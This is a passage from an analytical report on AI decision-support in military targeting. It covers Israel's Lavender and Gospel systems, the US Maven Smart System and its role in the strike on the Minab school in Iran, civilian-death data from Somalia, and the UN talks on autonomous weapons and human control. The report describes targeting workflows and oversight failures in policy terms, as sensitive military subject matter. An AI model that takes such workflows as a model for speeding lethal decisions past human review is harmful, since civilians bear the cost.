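The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the military mostly describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did. Both could be true if the military required an independent examination but accepted 20 seconds of listening as one. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

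### What outsiders can check

The military's claim that no system tries to predict who is a militant is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by "Colonel Yoav", the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. +972 Magazine obtained the footage and slides. He described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said that his team ranked the results and set a threshold. He also stressed that people made the final decisions, and the military may mean that the software never makes them.

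The two sides disagree less about munitions. CNN reported a US intelligence estimate that about 45% of the air-delivered munitions Israel had used were unguided, which means most were guided. The estimate and the officers' account can both be true if Israel used the unguided bombs mainly on junior targets.

According to United Nations figures for the first month, 6,120 of the dead, more than half, came from 1,340 families. This is good evidence that Israel often bombed homes with families inside, but it doesn't show whether Lavender, the Gospel or an analyst had picked those homes. Amnesty International investigated a 10 October strike that killed 40 people in an apartment building, and found that a Hamas member lived there but was out at the time. That supports the officers' claim that nobody confirmed whether targets were at home, but it is weak evidence about Lavender, because the army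 approved automatic use of the lists more than a week later.

The officers' dates also don't fit together well. One officer, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two and then stopped to save bombs. Others said that the general approval came after about two weeks, and that the tracking lists grew to tens of thousands a few weeks later. If E. is right, Lavender's unchecked lists may have led to far fewer strikes than readers might infer from the figure of 37,000, which counts people marked. Nobody has published how many of them Israel attacked.

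Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) examines whether phone location data is accurate enough for a strike, another question that outsiders can study. The American attacks on Iraqi leaders in 2003 had already shown how badly strikes based on such data can go. Outsiders cannot establish the error rate or the length of review without the military's records. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* finds that the evidence points to speed more than accuracy, but accepts that nobody can fully verify the claims unless the military opens its systems. Time-stamped approvals and the results of the sample check would resolve much of the uncertainty.

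### The software and the rules on civilian deaths

The rules on acceptable deaths probably contributed more to the civilian deaths than Lavender's errors did. After 7 October the army decided that it could kill any member of Hamas's armed wing at home, a practice it had previously reserved for senior commanders. In the first weeks, the officers said, it accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. An American general who had helped run the campaign against Islamic State said his own limit for a low-level commander was typically zero.

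One officer, A., gave the example of a house with one militant and ten civilians. If the air force bombed 100 such houses and Lavender was wrong about 10 of the men, the bombs would kill 90 militants and 1,010 civilians, including the 10 men marked by mistake. A perfect reviewer would stop the 10 wrong strikes and save 110 people, but 900 civilians would still die in the strikes on actual militants. A limit of five civilian deaths per strike would stop all 100 strikes. B. recalled that attacking became "really difficult" when the army temporarily cut the limit to five, because his team could not bomb a house while the whole family was home.

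The software still mattered because it let the army apply the rule to more people than it could have found and tracked without automation. A limit of 20 civilian deaths per target allows up to 1,000 deaths when applied to 50 senior commanders, and up to 100,000 when applied to 5,000 junior militants (the numbers of targets are invented). The army would have had little reason to track so many people without the new rule. The officers said the fixed limit also saved time because nobody had to weigh each case.

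The highest limits on civilian deaths had little to do with Lavender. On 17 October, before the army approved automatic use of the lists, it bombed the Al-Bureij refugee camp to kill Ayman Nofal, who commanded Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade. Israeli intelligence probably did not need Lavender's 1-to-100 score to identify a commander of his rank. A source said the army had authorised the deaths of about 300 civilians in the strike.

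## The Maven Smart System and the strike on the Minab school

The Maven Smart System, the United States' software for building target lists, covers more of the targeting chain than the Gospel or Lavender. It gathers intelligence from many sources on one map, helps staff choose targets, proposes weapons and passes on the order to strike. American forces used it in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. In the first hours of the war, two American cruise missiles destroyed a primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children.

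### From drone video to target lists

The Pentagon began Project Maven in April 2017 with the narrower aim of using software to find and mark vehicles and people in drone video, a technique called computer vision. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones had recorded more video than analysts could watch, and nobody ever looked at some of it. Much of what the public knows about the project comes from a book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), she credits a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor, with much of the vision behind the project.

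Google was an early partner but pulled out after more than 3,000 of its employees signed a protest letter, as Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* reports. Palantir, which specialises in combining data, took over. Its Maven Smart System put the computer-vision detections on the same map as radar, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces. Before that, analysts had to consult several disconnected systems, and sometimes printouts from terminals in different places, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington research centre. By 2024 US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, was drawing on 179 data sources.

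Maven later incorporated a large language model. Analysts can ask it questions in ordinary words, request possible courses of action, or have it look for patterns in thousands of detections. The model has been Anthropic's Claude, so the company's dispute with the Pentagon also affected Maven. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest.

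Every combatant command now has the system. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and Palantir says the number doubles every six months. On that basis, CSIS estimated about 80,000 users for May 2026. On 9 March 2026, nine days after the Minab strike, the deputy secretary of defence, Steve Feinberg, wrote that Maven would become a programme of record, with a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget.

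### From a yellow box to a strike order

The Pentagon's public demonstrations show how a strike moves through the system. The table follows the sequence CSIS describes, with the truck-mounted launcher from the earlier example as the target.

| On the screen | What the software does | What the person decides |
|---|---|---|
| A yellow box appears around the truck in live video | Detects an object and labels it | Whether the label is right |
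| The user selects the box | Shows what other sources hold about the same place | Whether the truck is a target |
| A list of available aircraft, guns and missiles opens | Ranks them, for example by time to strike, distance and fuel | Which one to use |
| The user orders the strike | Passes on the order | Whether to go ahead |
| Images of the site arrive | Displays the sensor feeds | Whether the strike worked |

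A person makes a decision in every row, but some of these decisions are much easier to make from the screen than others. To choose a weapon, the user compares distances and fuel, and the screen shows both. To decide whether the truck is a launcher, the user has to know whether the label and the data behind it are right, and the easiest evidence to get is what the system has already collected. Manson describes the display as "Google Earth for war", a map of white dots that carry details such as coordinates and whether something is friend or foe. Unless the display also shows when somebody last checked those details, the user can't distinguish a dot based on a seven-year-old photograph from one based on a photograph taken this morning.

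Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next. Much of that effort was surely wasted, but each handover may also have given someone new a chance to ask what the target was. Without a count of the errors people caught at those handovers, it is hard to know whether merging the systems removed a useful check.

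A naval base or a barracks usually reaches the target list without a yellow box, because intelligence staff entered its name, location and category in a database years earlier. Someone else has therefore made the decision in the first row of the table before a planner sees the target. The Minab school reached the list this way, so the accuracy of Maven's computer vision probably had little to do with the strike.

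### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known claim about Maven is that 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work in 2022 that had required 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) repeats this claim from a 2024 analysis by CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. It also says the corps' first experiment with the system, in August 2020, did not go especially well.

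According to a more carefully worded assessment that CSIS quotes, a cell of roughly 20 people from the corps, in a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024, matched the performance of the 2003 invasion's time-critical targeting cell, which "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff. This seems to compare the people inside one cell with everyone who supported the other. The corps' 20 presumably also depended on people outside the cell who collected the intelligence and maintained the software. The assessment also compares exercises with a real war.

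The reduction in staff would still be large if the true ratio were ten to one instead of a hundred to one, but it doesn't measure how many of the targets were right. About 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003 killed none of them, so an army could match that war's efficiency and still be badly wrong about whom it was bombing.

Cukor gives the best reason to think that such time savings could improve judgement. He said that before these tools, staff spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. An analyst with 100 minutes per target would therefore spend only 3 of them on analysis. If software did all the gathering, the analyst could study one target for 100 minutes, or 33 targets for 3 minutes each. Under the time assumption, something close to the first outcome would happen. Maven's supporters mostly advertise the second, since they measure its benefits by the number of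 targets.

An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced Maven's computer-vision models, told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If the two gains multiply, an hour's work takes 72 seconds. A cell of 20 people that made 1,000 decisions an hour would have the same 72 seconds for each one:

20 people × 3,600 seconds ÷ 1,000 decisions = 72 seconds.

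This assumes that one person makes each decision, that the decisions are divided equally, and that nobody takes a break, answers a message or checks a colleague's work. If two people have to look at every target, each has 36 seconds per target.

The average doesn't prove that the cell would be careless, because it also counts decisions to reject useless candidates. If 900 of the 1,000 are obviously useless and take 10 seconds each, the cell can spend ten and a half minutes on each of the other 100. The capacity assumption might then hold, as long as the cell can tell which cases are difficult, but it would review a wrong record quickly if the record looked ordinary.

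In March 2026, Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that 50 to 100 people had spent six months planning strikes on about 1,000 targets in the second Gulf War, and that one person had done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks in the war with Iran. If the earlier planners worked 40-hour weeks, they had roughly 50 to 100 hours per target. One person working 12 hours a day for two weeks would have about five minutes for each of 2,000 targets. That might be enough time to confirm a well-documented air base, but it is hardly enough to discover that a record is out of date.

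CSIS says that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, "a tenfold increase over what was possible" before, but it doesn't name the earlier campaign it is using for comparison. The Trump administration put the total at 11,000 after about a month. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but this is the rate of strikes. Planners had prepared many of the targets beforehand and could have spent much longer studying them. CSIS also writes that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it cites no measurement of either.

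### Before and after Maven in Somalia

Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), citing Manson's book, reports that the first generation of models had a detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. These figures are a poor guide to the software of 2026, and "accuracy" could mean either the share of objects the models detected or the share of their detections that were correct. An analyst who relied on the models would have overlooked many objects in the first case, and might have accepted a false detection when tired in the second.

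American forces introduced Maven in Somalia, at Baledogle airbase, in December 2017. The project had trained its first models on thousands of hours of drone video from the country. Colin Carroll, who led the integration of the software, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars such as Afghanistan.

In November 2026, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined what happened to civilians there before and after Maven arrived, using records from Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm. The Intercept published the analysis as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Deaths per strike can be calculated from the counts in Bot Mutiny's summary.

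| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at a minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The shares in the last row represent about 9 strikes before Maven and a little over 30 after it. With such small numbers, chance alone could easily produce the difference between the two shares.

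Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened the rules for strikes there. The old rules had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. At about the same time, the military made more use of private contractors. Looser rules could well have produced both more strikes and more deaths per strike without any new software.

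Shabibi could not separate strikes that used Maven from those that didn't, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which ones did. A comparison with a country where the rules changed in the same way but Maven arrived later would help. Records of AI use in each strike would help more, but the United States may not keep them, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. Without those records, the Pentagon could not separate the strikes either.

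Shabibi concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support this, but they don't show that Maven caused the increase. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the company would need the same kind of evidence to establish that.

A 2019 strike suggests how computer vision could cause harm even when it works. American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha, and most of their sensors were pointed at it. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat said he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. His friends died, and he lost an arm. The US military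 rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

If Barakat's account is right, the software detected a real vehicle but could not identify who was in it. A better detector shows commanders more objects, including some they would otherwise have left alone, and somebody has to work out what each one is.

### A school on former military land

Anyone could have learned online that the site in Minab held a school. The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful force in Iran's military. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls,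 a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a public website, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that the attack came as parents were hurrying to take their children home. Video and satellite images indicate that at least one Tomahawk cruise missile hit the compound, where at least seven explosions left marks along a line about 325 metres long. Trump said Iran might have Tomahawks, but American officials offered no evidence. The number of deaths is less certain. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers, while Amnesty International counted 156 people, including 120 children.

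A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact", according to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*. If so, the missiles did not stray from a target next door. Planners had the building's exact location but were wrong about what it was. In the 2003 strikes on Iraq's leaders, by contrast, planners knew whom they wanted to hit but had only a rough idea of where those leaders were.

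### How an old label reached the target list

The public account of what went wrong inside the American targeting system is much harder to check, because it comes mostly from unnamed people who described an inquiry that the Pentagon has not released. Bloomberg has published the two most detailed versions, in June and September.

The June report, published in the Los Angeles Times as *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), traces the error to 2019, when an intelligence analyst reviewing possible targets noticed changes at the site and recorded a remark in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to MIDB, the 1980s database that supplies official target data. Other staff reviewed the building several more times in later years, but nobody updated its entry.

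The correction assumption is usually about whether a person will spot the mistake. In this case someone apparently spotted it almost seven years before the strike, but their remark never reached the commanders. A review stops a wrong strike only if someone notices the error, the information reaches the people who decide, and they act on it. If each step has an 80% chance of success, all three succeed only about 51% of the time.

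The Pentagon's targeting doctrine describes MIDB as the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists. A school that staff have entered as a naval facility is therefore unlikely to appear on the no-strike list. A planner who compared the two lists would find no conflict, but only because both came from the same database.

The Pentagon had long known about the problem. Some of its targeting data for Syria in the mid-2010s turned out to be 10 or 20 years old. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies". Its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The assumption that the data was accurate was therefore weak before anyone fed it into Maven.

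The Los Angeles Times' September report, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), describes the weeks before the war. According to officials involved in the inquiry, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to finalise targets. Staff had once spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets and checking that they served the operation's aims, but with Maven they did much of this in several minutes.

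The Revolutionary Guard's navy was a high priority for Centcom. The school's record, which still listed it as a Guard facility, went into Maven with other potential targets, and the school became a recommended target for the first day. It remains unclear whether that recommendation came from a software ranking or a planner's choice.

The first leaks, in March, differed from the later accounts. One person said the building had been identified as a factory, while another said an arms depot stood in the same area and didn't know whether the Americans had confused the two. These may be loose descriptions of one mistaken entry, but they are a good reason not to treat the later accounts as settled.

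Specialists in preventing civilian harm might have caught the mistake. In past years, they had routinely mapped the civilians around a proposed target, though no rule required it. Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for this work by about 90%, and Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one, though it later regained a handful. None of these specialists looked at the Minab site before the strike. Bloomberg notes that their check might not have raised doubts, but someone mapping civilian life would look for things like a football pitch and a separate entrance.

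Commanders can also order target vetting, an optional step in which officials review new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that it would be "unthinkable" to skip this step for the first day of a campaign. Centcom vetted targets before the war, but if the school was among them, the vetting did not prevent the strike.

Nothing about the target required haste, because a school building can't move as a rocket launcher can. The deadline came from the plan to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. Surprise has military value, but leaving out one doubtful building would have reduced a strike on 1,000 targets by 0.1%.

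A quick check was also feasible. Spending ten minutes comparing each of 1,000 targets with a recent commercial satellite image and a public map would have taken 167 hours, or one working day for 21 people. Such a check could probably have identified a school with a website and a painted playground. Updating the whole database would have taken far longer. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, intelligence staff needed more than a year to update the critical information on several thousand targets there.

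### Warnings that people expected or ignored

Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, according to officials cited by Bloomberg, who could not explain why the staff expected this. If that is right, these staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. This is an error of omission of a kind that experiments on automation bias have rarely been able to measure.

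In July, however, CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's targeting systems did carry warnings that some Iranian records were outdated and needed review, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of the sources said the reason was "expediency" and that the decision had directly contributed to the strike on the school, according to Straight Arrow News. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* places the alerts within the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

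Both accounts could be true. The warnings may have appeared in the databases but not in Maven, or junior staff may have been waiting for an alert that their commanders had already seen and overruled. But the two accounts call for different remedies. If the staff misunderstood the software, better training or a clearer display might have saved the school. Neither would have made much difference if the commanders knew the records were old and chose to act quickly anyway. Minab would then resemble Gaza, where the army knew, according to the officers, that its check could catch few errors.

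It would also help to know how many records carried a warning. Suppose 400 of 1,000 records were marked as outdated, but only 4 of those 400 buildings had changed use. A commander who ignored every warning would be right 99% of the time, and would eventually come to see the warnings as a formality. Resolving 400 warnings would also take staff and time, and the plan for the first day left little of either.

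Since the strike, Palantir has added features to Maven that review the underlying intelligence again and flag inconsistencies. They have already caught some anomalies, a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg. In June the Pentagon introduced a similar AI project, and some targeting experts hope that automatic comparison with public sites such as Google Maps will flag anomalies for people to review. These additions are sensible, and the map comparison could supply the independent evidence that MIDB's own lists could not. But they also give staff more reason to expect a warning when something is wrong. Since people tend to check less when automation is reliable, they may be even less likely to catch an error that the new features miss.

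### Old records, hurried people and the software

Palantir says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users of such tools often come to understand them in ways that differ from the contract. Palantir has people inside Centcom's headquarters to keep the software running, so it may have been able to learn what users expected, though nobody has shown that it did.

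There is a good case for blaming people and old data. The wrong entry predated Centcom's use of Maven for this war, and the United States made much the same mistake in 1999 with the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The New York Times reported in March that investigators had looked into whether AI models or data programs caused the error. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, points out that nothing published since shows that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school.

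But this doesn't fully clear the software. Maven made it practical to assemble a very large target list in very little time, which left less human attention for each record. Without it, planners might have struck fewer targets on the first day and spent longer on each. Or they might have started months earlier and worked through the same old records by hand. Political leaders and commanders chose to hurry, and Maven made that possible. Most likely, the error came from the database, and the hurry kept people from finding it.

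Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, defended the use of AI in a post on 11 March. He wrote that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI can shorten processes from hours or even days to seconds. On the same day, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) stated that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible for the school strike.

No published evidence contradicts the first half of Cooper's statement, even for Minab. People chose the priorities, approved the list and launched the missiles. The responsibility assumption also requires that these people can fairly answer for the strike. Whoever gave the final approval relied on an entry someone else had made years earlier, and perhaps on a warning system that some staff wrongly believed existed. If CNN's sources are right, however, the commanders knew the records were outdated and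 could have stopped the strike, so they can fairly answer for it.

### The unreleased report and the UN mission

Cooper ordered the full inquiry in March and appointed an Air Force general from outside Centcom to lead it. Members of Congress say that the general submitted a first version in April and that Centcom has held it since, according to Egypt Independent. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) published an Associated Press reconstruction, which noted that there was still no final accounting after more than 120 days. Trump told Fox News that month that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. In September, officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for several months. The Pentagon does not appear to have published it.

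The delay makes the evidence about Maven weaker than the amount of coverage might suggest. The accounts come from people who may have reasons to blame others. Someone at Centcom might prefer to blame the database, someone who worked on the database might blame the commanders, and Palantir has a product to defend. The 2019 remark is relatively well supported, since several news organisations have reported versions of it and it should exist as a dated entry. The claim that staff relied too much on Maven is based on what officials say other people believed, and it needs support from the inquiry's interviews.

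The UN mission reached a harsher conclusion in September. It said the United States had not done "everything feasible" to check whether the building was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It also found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would apply. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report, and a senior administration official said the United States does not target civilians.

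Cooper had told Congress in May that the school stood on an active cruise missile base, but a fence had separated the school from the base for about ten years. Amnesty International has called on Iran to move civilians away from military installations where feasible. The school's location could explain why the site attracted attention, but being next to a base does not make a school a lawful target.

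Much of the legal argument depends on how "feasible" is interpreted. Planners could verify very little in the few minutes they spent on some of the work in February, but in the years before they could have verified almost anything about a building that never moved. A commander who sets an unnecessary deadline can't reasonably use it as an excuse for not checking. The phrase "beyond negligence" is harder to assess without the Pentagon's report. It seems fair if commanders saw a warning about the school's record and went ahead, but the mission's case is considerably weaker if the only warning was a remark from 2019 in a tool that they never used.

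## The UN talks on autonomous weapons and the meaning of human control

People approved the strike on Minab, but diplomats in Geneva have worked since 2014 on weapons that attack without anyone's approval. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that all the others support.

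### What "meaningful" was meant to add

Campaigners supplied much of the vocabulary used in the talks. Human Rights Watch began calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in 2012, and in 2013 Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, argued for "meaningful human control" over attacks. Human Rights Watch (2025) and the Stop Killer Robots coalition, which it co-founded, have used that phrase ever since.

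Hardly any government wants weapons that nobody controls, so the important word in the demand for "meaningful human control" was "meaningful". Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls the weapon in a sense, but has no idea what it will hit. For control to be meaningful, that person also needs information about the weapon and the target, time to consider it, and the power to intervene. The bomber crew over al-Mansour in 2003 had the power to hold their fire, but no information about who was in the building.

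Information has been the hardest of the three to get into a legal text. Article 36 (2025) still listed it as one of two major gaps in the UN draft, which did not clearly require users to adequately understand a system and its potential effects where they use it.

Verdict's *ICRC: International limits on autonomous weapon systems are needed* summarises a more practical version, proposed in 2020 by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. They wanted limits on the weapon's targets and tasks, limits on the setting (for example, only places without civilians), and a user who can supervise and step in. The first two apply before launch and don't depend on anyone staying alert. A weapon that can attack only warships, in a stretch of sea without civilians, will make fewer mistakes for an operator to catch.

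### From "meaningful" to "control and human judgement"

Governments never agreed on the word "meaningful" to describe human control. In 2019 the CCW's group of governmental experts agreed on eleven guiding principles, which kept people responsible for decisions on the use of weapons but did not specify how much control this required. The ICRC asked for binding rules to retain "sufficient human control and judgement" in *Autonomous weapons* (2021), a statement to the group, because the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target, or the exact time and place of the attack. The weapon applies force when something nearby matches its "target profile", a generalised description of a type of target.

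From 2024 the group worked on a draft by its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* of 18 December 2025 uses the phrase "Context-appropriate human judgement and control". Like "appropriate" in the US directive, "context-appropriate" lets the level of control vary without setting a minimum. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, in den Bosch had asked delegations earlier that year whether the term meant that people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the system selected a target.

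Human Rights Watch accepted either term in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) because it cared more about the substance. It wanted an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack such control, but the draft only set out duties to maintain it.

By the summer of 2026 the draft had something more useful than an adjective. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) picks out four elements of its paragraph 36:

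- oversight by a responsible chain of command
- limits on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements
- assurance that only a human can change the target and mission parameters
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon

An inspector could check most of these. The number of attacks a weapon may make, for example, is a matter of fact, but two governments can argue for years about whether control was "sufficient".

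The group adopted its final text by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. The following week, In den Bosch presented it to a preparatory meeting. According to the automatic transcript that accompanies the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, he described a requirement of control and human judgement "to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict". The American delegate also spoke of "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch had strongly recommended applying "human" to both nouns. Read literally, the new word order allows "control" to include a machine's own safeguards, such as software that stops an attack at a boundary on the map. This may matter little in practice, since Human Rights Watch took the adopted text to require human control.

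Italy's delegate added that people exercise this judgement and control "directly or indirectly", which answers in den Bosch's earlier question. A commander can therefore meet the requirement before launch, as under the American policy.

The late changes to the rest of the text were more serious. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), states including Russia and the United States insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. The final version no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. In den Bosch said that the measures to reduce risk are still based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. That preserves part of the demand for information, but an investigator who wants to know why a weapon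 selected one lorry over another needs a record of what it did, which traceability would have provided.

Some practical measures remained, and Italy welcomed them. Panama regretted the loss of others that would have guided states on how to apply judgement and control. France listed limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters among the missing elements that needed more work.

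Türkiye joined the consensus only on certain understandings. Its delegate told the United Nations meeting on 4 September that the phrase "control and human judgment" set no legal standard beyond existing law and did not require constant, direct human control. If other governments read the phrase the same way, the group has agreed on wording more than on a rule.

### A mandate without a treaty

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November and ended in the early hours of 21 November. It gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 they are to recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference's president, Julien Thoni, told reporters it had settled on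 "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". In a separate Anews report, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, used "elaborate" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open".

About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press, citing Reuters. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95. In September, 76 countries had supported negotiations, including 70 members of the convention, or about 55% of its membership.

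Support looked larger still in New York, where a committee of the UN General Assembly voted in October for a resolution calling on CCW states to negotiate rules. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, according to allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Not all 163 necessarily want a binding treaty, as states still disagree about the legal form. Any one of the opponents could also stop a treaty in Geneva, even though all five together could not stop the resolution in New York.

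Brazil, Austria and five other states had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Austria's delegate argued in September that without legal clarity, each country would interpret the law differently and undermine it. Another mandate just to talk would not settle the open questions. Panama was so doubtful about more talks that it proposed at most five days of meetings if the experts received a mandate like the last one.

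The Straits Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* reports that the United States and Russia consider existing law sufficient. The American delegate also argued that experts had not had time to work out in detail how existing rules apply, or when a state should review a weapon it has modified. The delegate asked for a mandate of several years, with more sessions and specialist subgroups, and for governments to share their practice voluntarily. These requests are reasonable, since software can change after a state has approved a weapon, but they don't explain why the result should not be legally binding. Experts could work through the same details while negotiating a treaty.

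Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and said that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm of war. He also called human control important for obeying the law, but wanted each state to choose its "specific forms and methods". An army could then decide that listening to a voice for 20 seconds was enough human control. So Russia and the Red Cross can both endorse human control while disagreeing about whether anyone outside an army may judge if the army has it.

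The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that the conference had missed the chance to start negotiating. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) says the organisation can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which a weapon aimed at people would not pose a significant risk of breaking the law. For example, the weapon might not detect that a soldier has surrendered or been wounded since it was activated.

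For targets other than people, the ICRC would allow only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. This would exclude a bus, which may carry troops in the morning and be an ordinary bus again by the time the weapon strikes. But restricting the type of target is not always enough. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, pointed out that a weapon that hunts radars could hit one on infrastructure that civilians also use, according to Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*. The ICRC's proposal would therefore also need limits on where the weapons can be used. The summer draft contained neither the ban on targeting people nor the restriction to military objects, so the ICRC had to ask for both to be added.

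### Where the definition draws the line

The measures in the UN text apply only to weapons that fit its definition. On 4 September, In den Bosch put his reading of that definition on record. In his reading, the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its makers intended. It does not cover a system when the system attacks a "specific group of targets", such as one particular formation, that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined". If people only name a class of targets and the system decides which objects belong to it, the definition applies.

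This closely resembles the US directive's distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The difference is real, because a person who has picked out one truck has at least considered that truck.

But it also treats human approval as enough to put a weapon outside the rules. Suppose a drone finds vehicles, classifies them and attacks by itself. A government that wants to avoid the rules adds a button and has an operator press it within three seconds of each alert. The operator learns nothing about the vehicles and the drone makes the same mistakes, but the government can now claim that a person determined every target. Complying with limits on time, place and type of target would be much harder than adding a button.

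Decision-support systems mostly fall outside the proposed rules for the same reason. Lavender's score worked much like the target profile that the ICRC described in 2021. The proposed ban on targeting people would clearly have covered a weapon that acted on the score by itself, but it would not have applied to Lavender because an officer approved each name.

A lawyer could argue from In den Bosch's words "have themselves determined" that an officer who checks only whether a voice is male has determined the person's sex and nothing else. But In den Bosch was explaining how particular groups of targets are treated, and governments that resist new rules are unlikely to accept such a broad reading.

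Another difficulty arises when functions are spread over several machines. Article 36 warned in *Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons* that the words "an integrated combination" in an earlier draft could suggest that all the functions must be in one physical unit. In the chain of satellite, drone and artillery that RUSI described, no single machine performs every function in the definition, even if no person makes a choice between them.

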